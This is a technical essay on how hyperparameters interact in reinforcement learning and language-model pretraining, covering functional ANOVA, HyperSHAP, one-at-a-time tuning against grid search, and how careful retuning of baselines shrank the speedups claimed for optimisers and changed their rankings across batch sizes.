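The simplest check is to plot the score against one hyperparameter, with a separate line for each value of a second. If the two don't interact, the lines are parallel. In the invented example of a regulariser at two learning rates, the score goes from 0.80 at the high rate to 0.78 at the low rate with the regulariser, and from 0.50 to 0.85 without it. The lines cross because the regulariser improves the score at the high rate and lowers it at the low rate.

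*AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this plot for more hyperparameters, called individual conditional expectation curves. Each curve shows how the score changes with one hyperparameter while the others stay at one combination of values. Few sweeps include all the runs needed to draw these curves, so the paper fills in the missing scores with a surrogate model, which predicts the scores of untried configurations from the tried ones.

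A partial dependence plot averages all these curves into one. In the example, the low learning rate is better only without the regulariser, but the averaged curve goes from 0.65 at the high rate to 0.815 at the low rate, which makes a low rate look better in general. A partial dependence plot of two hyperparameters, usually drawn as a heat map, shows how those two interact, but it still averages over the rest and can hide an interaction among three.

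Rank correlation between a hyperparameter and the score can miss interactions too, because opposite effects cancel, as they largely did in Bell and colleagues' image classifiers. If two settings of another hyperparameter scored 0.80 and 0.40 with the regulariser, and 0.40 and 0.80 without it, both hyperparameters would have zero correlation with the score. Rank correlation can also miss a hyperparameter that works best in the middle of its range, even when it doesn't interact with any other hyperparameter.

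### Splitting the variance with functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each hyperparameter alone and how much from combinations. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a configuration, with the choice of method as one of its entries, and let F(x) be its expected score. The decomposition is

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + terms for three or more hyperparameters

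Here f₀ is the average score over all configurations. The main effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average score when hyperparameter i has the value xᵢ, minus f₀. The joint effect fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the average score at that pair of values, minus f₀ and both main effects. If the hyperparameters vary independently, the variances of all these terms add up to the total variance of F, so each term accounts for a share of it.

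The average of the four scores in the example is 0.7325. The rest takes a few subtractions:

| Term | Calculation | Size | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulariser | 0.79 − 0.7325 | ±0.0575 | 0.0033 | 18% |
| Learning rate | 0.815 − 0.7325 | ±0.0825 | 0.0068 | 36% |
| Interaction | 0.80 − 0.7325 − 0.0575 + 0.0825 | ±0.0925 | 0.0086 | 46% |

The interaction has the largest share, so neither average describes the table well.

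These shares depend on how often the sweep uses each value. If only one run in ten uses the high learning rate, the regulariser's share falls to 5%, the learning rate's rises to 42% and the interaction's to 53%. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the same problem. Two hyperparameters each add 1 to the score when they have the right value, but one has two possible values and the other has, say, ten. With uniform sampling, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09. Functional ANOVA therefore rates the second as about a third as important as the first, although setting either correctly adds the same amount to the score.

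A table with one seed per cell will almost always show some interaction, even if none exists, because the random errors rarely cancel exactly. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.05, the regulariser's average advantage also has a standard error of 0.05, but the difference between its advantages at the two learning rates has a standard error of 0.10. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average advantage takes four times as many runs.

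### Which interactions can reverse a ranking

When two methods use the same settings, every term of the decomposition that doesn't involve the method cancels out of the gap between them. Learning rate and batch size may interact strongly, but if their interaction is the same for both methods, it can't change which method wins at a given setting. A comparison should therefore focus on the terms that combine the method with another factor. The other terms still matter for tuning each method.

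Suppose two methods are compared at two equally frequent settings. Let m be the size of the method's main effect and i the size of the interaction. The gap between the methods is 2(m + i) at one setting and 2(m − i) at the other, so it changes sign exactly when i is larger than m. In the example, the gaps are 2(0.0575 + 0.0925) = 0.30 and 2(0.0575 − 0.0925) = −0.07. A flip therefore requires the interaction's share to exceed the method's share, rather than a fixed fraction of the total. With more than two settings, this comparison is only a rough guide, since a method could lose badly at one rare setting and win slightly everywhere else.

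An interaction that explains little of the variance can still reverse the ranking of two methods with similar scores. Suppose method A scores 0.45 at the high learning rate and 0.80 at the low one, and method B scores 0.40 and 0.83. A wins by 0.05 at the high rate and loses by 0.03 at the low one. Yet the learning rate accounts for 98.9% of the variance, the interaction for 1% and the method for less than 0.1%, so someone reading only these shares might ignore the interaction.

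### HyperSHAP and the runs it needs

HyperSHAP measures how much tuning can improve the score, rather than how much the score varies. For each subset of hyperparameters, it finds the best score available when only that subset is tuned and the rest stay at their defaults. It then uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit, to credit each hyperparameter with the average gain from adding it to the tuned subset, taken over all the orders in which the hyperparameters could be added. The interaction between two hyperparameters is the gain from tuning both together minus the sum of the gains from tuning each alone.

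In the example, the result depends heavily on the default:

| Default configuration | Gain from tuning the regulariser | Gain from tuning the learning rate | Gain from tuning both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser, high rate (0.50) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Regulariser, high rate (0.80) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Regulariser, low rate (0.78) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
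| No regulariser, low rate (0.85) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the worst default, the regulariser and the lower learning rate are substitutes: either one alone recovers most of the lost score, so their interaction is negative. Their Shapley values are 0.15 for the regulariser and 0.20 for the learning rate. From the second default, changing either setting alone gains nothing, and only changing both reaches 0.85. The last default is already the best configuration, so there is nothing to gain and no interaction, even though the four scores haven't changed.

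Wever and colleagues found a similar case of substitutes in a language model's training settings. The search had improved the model mostly by changing its initial learning rate. HyperSHAP showed that the optimiser's momentum was just as important and interacted negatively with the learning rate, so changing the momentum instead could have achieved a similar gain.

The exact calculation needs one tuning run per subset, or 128 for seven hyperparameters and 8,192 for thirteen, and each tuning run contains many training runs. This takes too much compute for most reinforcement learning, so Wever and colleagues use a surrogate model to predict scores. For each subset, they sample a batch of configurations, reset the hyperparameters outside the subset to their defaults and use the predicted scores. With up to 1,000 sampled configurations, the results were unstable and included interactions among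 many hyperparameters that shrank as the sample grew. The results at 10,000 and 100,000 were similar, so they used 10,000.

Those 10,000 values are predictions from the surrogate, which must first be fitted to real training runs. The paper's main benchmark supplies 2,000 trained configurations for each dataset, with only seven hyperparameters. Another experiment examined the surrogate inside a search tool with a budget of about 6,000 evaluations. Early in the search, the surrogate identified the most important hyperparameters, but it also showed large interactions because it was uncertain. It needed many more evaluations to get the interactions right. An analysis based on a small sweep may therefore report interactions that don't exist and miss some that do.

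In *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026) used HyperSHAP during a search to decide which hyperparameters to keep tuning. They tuned every hyperparameter for the first third of the trials, because HyperSHAP's estimates need data. Taking interactions into account didn't improve the search, probably because interactions are harder to learn than the importance of single hyperparameters.

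Hyperparameters seem to interact only a few at a time. In the benchmark that Wever and colleagues examined most closely, terms with up to three hyperparameters reproduced the full set of results almost perfectly. Someone comparing two methods doesn't need to measure every interaction. Running both methods at five learning rates, with five seeds per combination, takes 50 runs and directly tests whether the learning rate changes the comparison, at least for one choice of the other settings.

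### How common strong interactions are

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) provide the best-known evidence that interactions are weak in reinforcement learning. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, they studied PPO, DQN and SAC on small control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots. Functional ANOVA attributed most of the importance in each environment to one or two hyperparameters, but which ones varied between environments. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upwards, and the clip range, which limits how far an update can move the policy, mattered most on Pendulum. Partial dependence plots showed "almost no complex interaction patterns". Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible.

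That evidence is useful but narrow, because the partial dependence plots cover only SAC on Pendulum and PPO on Acrobot, two of the easiest tasks. The main sweeps changed one hyperparameter at a time, which can't reveal an interaction, so the data for the plots presumably came from the tuning runs. Eimer and colleagues also suspect that a low learning rate goes with more passes over each batch of experience. On Acrobot, one of their search tools returned a rate of 5·10⁻⁵ with 14 passes, against defaults of 10⁻³ and 10. However, random search returned an even lower rate, 10⁻⁶, with only 6 passes, and one configuration per search tool isn't enough to tell whether the two settings are related.

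Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, looked for interactions much more systematically on one task. Many environments build their reward from several parts, such as a bonus for approaching the target and a penalty for speed, and each part needs a weight. The team trained PPO on Lunar Lander with every combination of 100 values of a hyperparameter and 100 values of a reward weight, and averaged the results over ten seeds. They always scored the results by landing time, so changing the reward weights did not change how they measured success.

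The best discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, depended strongly on the weight for approaching the target. So did the best value of λ in generalised advantage estimation, a setting that controls how much PPO relies on its own predictions of future reward when judging an action. The best learning rate hardly depended on any of the reward weights, so the learning rate is not always the hyperparameter that interacts. This pattern makes sense because the discount factor and reward weights affect what the agent is trying to maximise, whereas the learning rate affects how quickly it learns to do so.

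They also tuned the hyperparameters and the reward weights separately and together on harder tasks, which allows a rough version of the HyperSHAP calculation. These are the median distances for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot:

| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights tuned | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Hyperparameters tuned | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both tuned | 5,433 | 6,033 |
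| Joint gain minus sum of separate gains | +339 | −859 |

With PPO, tuning the hyperparameters and reward weights together gained more than the sum of the gains from tuning each alone. With SAC, it gained less than that sum, so the two kinds of tuning partly replaced each other. On Ant, an easier robot, tuning only PPO's reward weights gained nothing, and tuning both did about as well as tuning only the hyperparameters. The calculation is rough because the joint search had to cover more settings with the same budget as each separate search.

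Larger surveys give less information about specific pairs of hyperparameters. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) collected scores for PPO, DQN and SAC over 21 environments, with 256 configurations and ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. Based on work by Mohan and colleagues, they think hyperparameter landscapes are less benign in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where earlier research had found landscapes regular enough that people could often tune hyperparameters independently.

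The ARLBench data are public, so others can look for interactions in them, but 256 configurations provide limited evidence. With 10 to 13 hyperparameters, there are 45 to 78 pairs to check. Dividing each hyperparameter's range into four parts leaves about 16 configurations for each combination of parts when looking at two hyperparameters, and only four when looking at three. Becktepe and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much data a reliable surrogate for reinforcement learning would need.

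### Why some studies find strong interactions and others don't

The studies disagree partly because they examined different interactions. Eimer and colleagues plotted hyperparameters against each other within one algorithm, and did not include the choice of algorithm or regulariser. Their plots could be smooth and free of interactions even if the learning rate changed which of two algorithms performed better. Orsini and colleagues included the regulariser as a hyperparameter in their sweep.

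The search range can also change the result a lot. For example, an agent might score 1 if two hyperparameters both have values that work, and 0 otherwise. The interaction then accounts for 5% of the variance in score if nine tenths of each range works, but 82% if only one tenth does. The scoring rule and the best configuration are the same in both cases. A wide sweep on a hard task, where most agents learn nothing, will tend to look like the second case. Such an interaction makes random search slower, but it doesn't by itself mean that the best value of one hyperparameter depends on the other.

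Searching narrow ranges can hide interactions. Suppose that near the default the score changes by roughly ax + by + cxy, where x and y are the distances of two hyperparameters from their defaults. Halving both ranges divides the variance from each main effect by 4 but the variance from the interaction by 16. A researcher who searches only near a good default may therefore see no interaction. That may be correct for settings near the default, but a new method may need settings far from it.

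Training two networks together probably makes interactions between hyperparameters stronger. In adversarial imitation learning, a low learning rate for the discriminator may partly replace a regulariser. An ordinary PPO agent on Acrobot has no discriminator. But SAC also trains several networks together, and its plots on Pendulum looked simple, so this can't be the whole explanation. Pendulum may be easy enough that many hyperparameter combinations work.

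Hyperparameters can also have different effects early and late in training. Mohan and colleagues divided training into phases and measured the hyperparameter landscape at the end of each phase, for DQN, PPO and SAC on Cartpole, Bipedal Walker and Hopper. The landscapes changed strongly over time. However, each new phase began from the best policy of the previous one, so the results mainly apply when hyperparameters can be changed during training. With fixed hyperparameters, a configuration that learns slowly at first has to continue from its own policy.

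### Training length can reverse a ranking too

The length of training can interact with the method like any other hyperparameter, though researchers often treat it as part of the benchmark. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared older Q-learning algorithms, which learn to predict the future reward of each action, on Atari games. One benchmark allows 100,000 interactions with each game, while the traditional one trains for 200 million frames. Papers on the short benchmark usually chose Rainbow-style baselines, which had done well on the long one. These algorithms learn the whole distribution of future reward, as do C51, QR-DQN and IQN.

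The dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, separates the value of a situation from the advantage of each action. With 100,000 interactions, it had by far the highest median score, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1:

| Algorithm | Median over games | Mean over games | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
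| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

The ranking from the short runs doesn't carry over to 200 million frames, where the algorithms that learn distributions are stronger. Dueling's lead in the short runs also depends on the summary statistic, since C51 and double Q-learning have slightly higher means, though only by about one standard error.

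Korkmaz explains the reversal with a bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. For a simplified linear model over K episodes, the bound grows roughly as d√K + √d·I·K, where d is the number of features the model uses and I is its unavoidable approximation error. A small model has less to learn, but its approximation error reduces its reward in every episode. Take a small model with d = 25 and I = 0.02, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 episodes is 3,500 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million episodes, it is 125,000 for the small model and 110,000 for the large one, which reverses their order.

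The theorem shows that such reversals are possible, but not that one happened for this reason on Atari, where the networks aren't linear. The short and long runs also differed in more than length, since Korkmaz lists separate hyperparameters for each. Korkmaz took the short-run settings from the paper on DrQ, a data-augmentation method built on the dueling network, so they may suit dueling better than IQN. Retuning each algorithm at both lengths would help separate the two explanations.

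DrQ's apparent success depended heavily on the choice of baseline. The original paper reported an 82% gain over a data-efficient version of Rainbow. Korkmaz finds a gain of only 11% over the plain dueling network, and a later reimplementation of DrQ scored below that network.

Checking learning curves for this kind of interaction takes little extra compute, because a single set of long runs shows which method leads at every shorter length. The check is less reliable when a schedule, such as a decaying learning rate, depends on the planned length. The curves don't always cross. In the PPO sweeps of Eimer and colleagues, good configurations tended to learn quickly and bad ones deteriorated soon after training began, so the order stayed fairly consistent throughout the runs.

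## Choosing between one-at-a-time tuning and a joint sweep

Seven hyperparameters with three candidate values each give 2,187 configurations. A researcher can train all of them, or change one hyperparameter at a time and finish in 15 runs. If the hyperparameters don't interact, both searches find the same best configuration, apart from noise. If they do interact, the one-at-a-time search can settle on a configuration that performs well below the best, and this may happen to only one of the methods being compared.

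### The search procedures and what they cost

The simplest procedure starts from a default configuration, changes one hyperparameter, and resets it before changing the next. With seven hyperparameters and two alternative values for each, this takes 15 runs, including the default. The researcher then combines the best value of each hyperparameter. Usually none of the 15 runs used that combination, so testing it takes a 16th.

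Greedy tuning can also keep each winning value before moving on to the next hyperparameter. This takes 15 runs too, but it always ends at a configuration it has already run. A third version averages the scores from a random sweep for each value of each hyperparameter, then combines the values with the best averages. Orsini and colleagues set up their final runs in roughly this way, then re-swept the two hyperparameters they knew to interact.

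Coordinate descent repeats greedy passes until a whole pass changes nothing. Each further pass takes up to 14 runs. When it stops, changing any one hyperparameter to another candidate value does not improve the score.

A full grid runs every combination of the listed values, so only noise can make it miss the best one. But each extra hyperparameter with three values triples the number of runs.

Random search draws every hyperparameter value at random, for as many runs as the budget allows. The chance that at least one of n runs lands in the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 54% for 15 runs and 95% for 59, however many hyperparameters there are. Random search works especially well when few hyperparameters affect the score. If only two of the seven do, 15 random runs have an 83% chance of including the best pair of values, because there are only nine pairs. The chance is 43%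 if three do and below 1% if all seven do. Random search also uses a new learning rate in every run, while the grid uses the same three rates 729 times each.

Model-based search fits a surrogate model to the results of finished runs and uses it to choose a configuration whose predicted performance is good or uncertain. It then trains with that configuration and refits the surrogate. Bayesian optimisation is the best-known kind.

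| Procedure | Runs for 7 hyperparameters with 3 values | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a time from a default | 15, plus 1 to check the result | The winning values may not work together |
| Greedy, one after another | 15 | The result depends on the start and the order |
| Coordinate descent | 15, plus up to 14 per further pass | It can stop where only a double change would help |
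| Full grid | 2,187 | The cost, and gaps between the listed values |
| Random search | Any number | It may miss a narrow good region |
| Model-based search | Any number | Its early predictions can be poor |

### Greedy tuning from two starting points

In the invented example of a regulariser at two learning rates, the scores at the high and low rates are 0.80 and 0.78 with the regulariser, and 0.50 and 0.85 without it. Suppose two researchers both tune the regulariser first and the learning rate second, but start from different rates:

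| Start | First step | Second step | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser, high rate (0.50) | Add the regulariser: 0.80, keep | Lower the rate: 0.78, reject | 0.80 |
| No regulariser, low rate (0.85) | Add the regulariser: 0.78, reject | Raise the rate: 0.50, reject | 0.85 |

One of them reports that the regulariser helps by 0.30, and the other reports that it hurts by 0.07. Each used three runs, and the full grid would have taken four.

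A second pass doesn't help the first researcher, because changing either hyperparameter alone lowers the score from 0.80. Tuning the learning rate first would have raised the score directly from 0.50 to 0.85. But with that order, a researcher who starts with the regulariser on gets stuck at 0.80. The hyperparameter tuned second keeps its starting value while the first is chosen, and in this example that value determines where the search ends.

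Testing each change separately and combining the winners does even worse. Adding the regulariser or lowering the rate alone raises the score from the default of 0.50 to above 0.78, but making both changes gives only 0.78. Choosing each setting by its average score leads to the same configuration, because the regulariser and the low rate each have the better average.

Coordinate descent can also get stuck when two hyperparameters have to move together, as the learning rate and batch size did in Bell and colleagues' image classifiers. Suppose the two are x and y steps from their best values, and the loss is 10(x − y)² + x². At x = y = 2 the loss is 4. Moving only x to 1 raises it to 11 and moving only y to 1 raises it to 14, so the search stops, although moving both would lower the loss to 1. Smaller steps help, since reducing x by s gives a loss of 10s² + (2 − s)², which is below 4 when s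 is less than about 0.36. Tuning the learning rate and the ratio of batch size to learning rate also helps, because changing the learning rate at a fixed ratio moves both.

### The case for changing one thing at a time

Textbooks on experimental design usually warn against changing one factor at a time, but some engineers have defended a greedy version of it. In the version described in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, reverts it otherwise, and stops after changing every factor once.

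In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared this rule with orthogonal arrays, which run a small, balanced fraction of the full grid. They simulated both on data from 66 measured responses in 27 published full-grid experiments. They measured how much each design improved the product, rather than how precisely it estimated each factor's effect, and showed how the gains varied with experimental error and interaction strength. In a later talk, *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments*, Frey (2008) reported large expected improvements and a high probability of exploiting interactions between two factors, "especially when these interactions are large".

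The rule can work well despite interactions because it tests each change at the current setting of the other factors, so the measured difference includes the interaction as well as the factor's own effect. In the regulariser example, four possible starts and two possible orders give eight searches. Half end at 0.80 and half at 0.85. None ends at 0.78, the result of choosing each factor by its separate average. Interactions can still stop the rule from finding the best configuration, but it does better than designs that ignore them.

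Noise is a bigger problem for one-at-a-time tuning. An eight-run orthogonal array for seven factors with two values each estimates every effect as the difference between two averages of four runs. If a single run has a standard deviation of σ, that difference has a standard error of 0.71σ. One-at-a-time tuning compares two single runs, which gives a standard error of 1.41σ, so it needs four seeds per configuration to match the array. Running these extra seeds is often feasible. With the compute for a grid of 2,187 single runs, a researcher could train 15 configurations with 145 seeds each.

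Greedy tuning is also safe when hyperparameters interact, as long as the best value of each one doesn't depend on the others, even if the size of its benefit does. Eimer and colleagues' smooth plots for PPO and SAC on easy control tasks suggest that this condition sometimes holds within one algorithm.

Starting from more than one place can protect a one-at-a-time search from missing the best combination. Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) proposed running several such searches with slightly different set-ups, such as different starting points, and pooling the conclusions. In the regulariser example, two searches whose starting points differ in both settings always find 0.85, whichever order they use. They take six runs and the full grid takes only four, so the grid is the better choice for two hyperparameters. With seven hyperparameters at three values each, two searches take 30 runs instead of the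 grid's 2,187.

These results are about improving one product. Comparing learning algorithms is more demanding. If a search stops 0.05 short of the best result for one method but finds the best configuration for the other, the measured gap between them is off by 0.05. When the true difference is smaller than that, the comparison can rank the methods wrongly, even if each result is adequate on its own.

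### Tuning again only what interacts

Between the single changes and the full grid there is a design that spends most of its runs on the hyperparameters likely to change the comparison. Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, a guide from Google researchers, divide hyperparameters into three groups:

- *Scientific* hyperparameters are the ones under study, such as the choice of regulariser.
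- *Nuisance* hyperparameters have to be tuned again for each value of the one under study, or the comparison is unfair.
- *Fixed* hyperparameters keep one value throughout, and the conclusion may not hold at other values.

The same hyperparameter can be in any of these groups, depending on the question. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a section of Google's playbook, uses a network's activation function as an example. It is under study if the question is which activation function works best. It is a nuisance if the question is whether the best five-layer network beats the best six-layer one, with several activation functions allowed. It is fixed if the question is whether a change helps networks with one particular activation function.

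To choose the groups, the researcher first picks what to study and treats everything else as a nuisance. That would be ideal with unlimited compute, but when compute is limited, every extra nuisance hyperparameter makes it more likely that some method ends up badly tuned. So the researcher moves hyperparameters into the fixed group one by one, when the caveat that fixing them adds to the results is less of a burden than tuning them. Hyperparameters that interact strongly with the one under study should move last. Functional ANOVA or a few plots from an earlier sweep can reveal these interactions.

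Without such records, the defaults in Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* are a reasonable start. The learning rate, its schedule, momentum and Adam's other coefficients are normally nuisance hyperparameters, because they tend to interact most with other changes. Whether to use a regulariser is something to study or fix, but its strength is a nuisance hyperparameter. A study of dropout should therefore compare no dropout with dropout at its best rate, not at an arbitrary one. The number of layers is usually studied or fixed, since it affects the resources needed to run the model. This advice rests partly on judgement, and the *Playbook* admits to not knowing "the optimal deep learning recipe".

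Two hyperparameters with the same name may also need separate treatment. The learning rates of Adam and of SGD with Nesterov momentum play similar roles, but the ranges that work typically differ by orders of magnitude, so giving both optimisers the same learning rate doesn't make the comparison fair.

Retuning only a few hyperparameters saves many runs. With seven hyperparameters of three values each, studying one, retuning two for each of its values and fixing the other four takes 3 × 9 = 27 runs. For the regularisers in adversarial imitation learning, a researcher might study the eight options that Orsini and colleagues used, while tuning the discriminator's learning rate over six values and observation normalisation over three. This takes 144 configurations per task, compared with 25,334 in their main sweep. Trying three strengths for each of the seven regularisers raises the total to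 396.

The simplest way to run this design is to do a separate search for each value of the studied hyperparameter, using any search procedure, and compare the best results. When there are too many values for that, a single search can cover the studied and nuisance hyperparameters together. Google then prefers quasi-random search, which spreads its points more evenly than random sampling does, and recommends Bayesian optimisation only once exploration is finished. Bayesian optimisation tends to concentrate its runs on whichever method looks better early on, so the other method may never be tested properly.

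### What careful tuning did to claimed speedups

Studies of language-model pretraining have tested these designs on a larger scale than any in reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and a lower loss means better predictions. The usual optimiser is AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay. Many papers have claimed that new optimisers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

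Such claims depend on how well the hyperparameters were searched. *Benchmarking Optimizers*, a set of university lecture notes, explains an argument from Choi and colleagues (2019). SGD is momentum with the momentum coefficient set to zero, so momentum includes SGD as a special case. With a perfect hyperparameter search, momentum could therefore never lose to SGD. If SGD wins an experiment by more than the noise, the search missed better settings for momentum.

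In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, using coordinate descent. They started each optimiser near the configuration in its original paper. At each step they tried every value on one hyperparameter's grid while holding the others fixed, and accepted a new value only if the loss fell by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until nothing improved. In one example, AdamW began at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup, the period during which the learning rate rises, brought it to 3.282, and halving the batch size brought it to 3.263.

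They ran this full search in six settings, with models of 130 million to about 500 million parameters. Repeating it everywhere would have taken too much compute, so they looked for hyperparameters they could stop tuning. In each setting, they collected every configuration with a loss within 0.0064 of the best. If one value of a hyperparameter appeared in these near-best configurations in every setting, they fixed the hyperparameter at that value. They had to retune the rest, which were the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, but only the learning rate for Muon and Kron, two newer optimisers.

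This is a practical way to sort hyperparameters into nuisance and fixed, and it would also work for methods instead of model sizes. But it has a gap because it checks each hyperparameter separately. In the regulariser example, the configurations within 0.05 of the best are the regulariser with the high rate and no regulariser with the low rate. "Regulariser" and "low rate" both appear in that list, so the test would allow fixing either. Fixing both gives 0.78, and that combination isn't in the list.

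Wen and colleagues measured speedup by the amount of data needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 1.4 billion tokens and another optimiser needs 1 billion, the other optimiser's speedup is 1.4. No optimiser had a speedup above about 1.4 over a tuned AdamW, and the highest at 1.2 billion parameters was only 1.1.

The weak baseline explains much of the difference. Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters. SOAP's developers were among the few who had run a separate sweep for the baseline, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

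Sharing settings between optimisers doesn't fix the problem, because the best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Even a tuned baseline can mislead. The developers of the Sophia optimiser tuned AdamW's peak learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best rate much lower than it is with proper shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' setting, Sophia offered no significant speedup for models under half a billion parameters.

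In pretraining, stopping runs that look bad early can discard the one that would have finished best. Some search tools do this automatically to save compute. Wen and colleagues found that some hyperparameter values made the loss drop quickly and then plateau, and that the ranking of optimisers could change several times as the learning rate decayed. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

### Tuning again for each model size

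Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to train when text is scarce but compute is not. They trained models of four sizes on repeated passes through the same 200 million tokens, and tuned the learning rate, number of passes (epochs) and weight decay for each size.

Their search is a simplified version of the coordinate descent that Wen and colleagues had first posted in 2025. It starts from a best guess and runs all the neighbours, meaning the configurations that move one hyperparameter up or down by one step. With three hyperparameters there are six. If a neighbour is better, the search moves to the best run so far and tries its neighbours. If none is better, it stops. These are the values it found:

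| | 150M parameters | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The largest models needed 32 times the conventional weight decay of 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew and closely followed 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

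Kim and colleagues then tried three schemes that required less compute. In the first, they kept the weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the other two hyperparameters for each model size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one, reversing their ranking. In the second, they tuned the weight decay only for the smallest model and used the resulting value, 0.8, for the rest. The loss still didn't fall steadily as size increased. In the third, they used the smallest model's number of epochs for the larger models, and the improvement from size levelled off much sooner.

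This is good evidence for the intermediate design. Weight decay interacts with model size, so someone comparing sizes has to retune it for each one. The paper calls its procedure joint tuning, but the search changed one hyperparameter at a time. The three schemes that did less tuning all failed because they carried a value over from another size or from convention. None was a test of whether a grid would have found better settings.

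Kim and colleagues argue that the search finds the true optimum under certain assumptions, such as the loss being convex (bowl-shaped) in each hyperparameter while the others stay fixed. That condition isn't enough. If the scores in the regulariser example changed linearly between the four corners, the loss would be convex in each hyperparameter separately, and the search could still stop at 0.80. Kim and colleagues also report that they found no counterexample in early experiments, which is the better reason to trust their results.

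Their runs also support judging configurations only at the end of training. With high weight decay, the loss fell much more slowly at first but dropped rapidly near the end and finished lower.

### When the best optimiser depends on batch size

Wen and colleagues found that optimisers that multiply gradients by whole matrices, such as Muon and SOAP, beat those that scale each weight's step separately. Around the same time, Semenov and colleagues ranked two optimisers of the second kind, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that the results differ mainly because of batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

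Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested this kind of explanation directly. They compared five optimisers at four batch sizes with a fixed budget of about 1.7 billion tokens, and tuned every optimiser separately at every batch size. Here are the final losses for the best three:

| Batch size in tokens | SOAP | Shampoo | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 3.2536 | 3.2650 | 3.2656 |
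| 512,000 | 3.2761 | 3.2809 | 3.2774 |
| 1 million | 3.2974 | 3.3090 | 3.3108 |
| 2 million | 3.3833 | 3.3622 | 3.3659 |

SOAP leads at the three smaller sizes and comes third at the largest, 0.021 behind Shampoo.

Dang and colleagues searched more carefully than most, which makes it less likely that the search failed for SOAP at 2 million tokens. For each learning rate, they tried the current value multiplied by ½, 1/√2, √2 and 2, and for weight decay they used a list of 32 values. They accepted a change only if the median loss improved by more than 0.002, with three repeats for gains below 0.006 and two for larger ones. After the last accepted change, they ran the next value up and the next value down for every tuned hyperparameter to confirm that no single step would help.

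That check can't detect a gain that needs two changes at once. For SOAP's nine tuned hyperparameters, it covers 18 neighbours but none of the 144 settings reached by moving two hyperparameters one step each. SOAP's chosen learning rate fell from 0.0127 at 512,000 tokens to 0.0064 at 1 million and then rose to 0.036 at 2 million, while Shampoo's rose gradually from 0.005 to 0.01 over the whole range. SOAP's jump may mean that its searches stopped in different places.

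A second experiment makes it less likely that a failed search explains the reversal. Dang and colleagues repeated the comparison with HyperBall, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of using weight decay. SOAP's learning rate now rose smoothly with batch size, and the winner still changed, from SOAP at 128,000 tokens (3.2585 against 3.2660) to Shampoo at 2 million (3.3390 against 3.3505). The formal check of neighbouring values covered only the weight-decay runs, but the reversal appeared in both searches, which used different settings. Shampoo's lead at 2 million tokens was smaller with HyperBall, at 0.012 compared with 0.021 with weight decay. Some of the smaller gaps mean little. At 1 million tokens with HyperBall, SOAP leads by 0.0003, far below the 0.002 that the search required before accepting a change.

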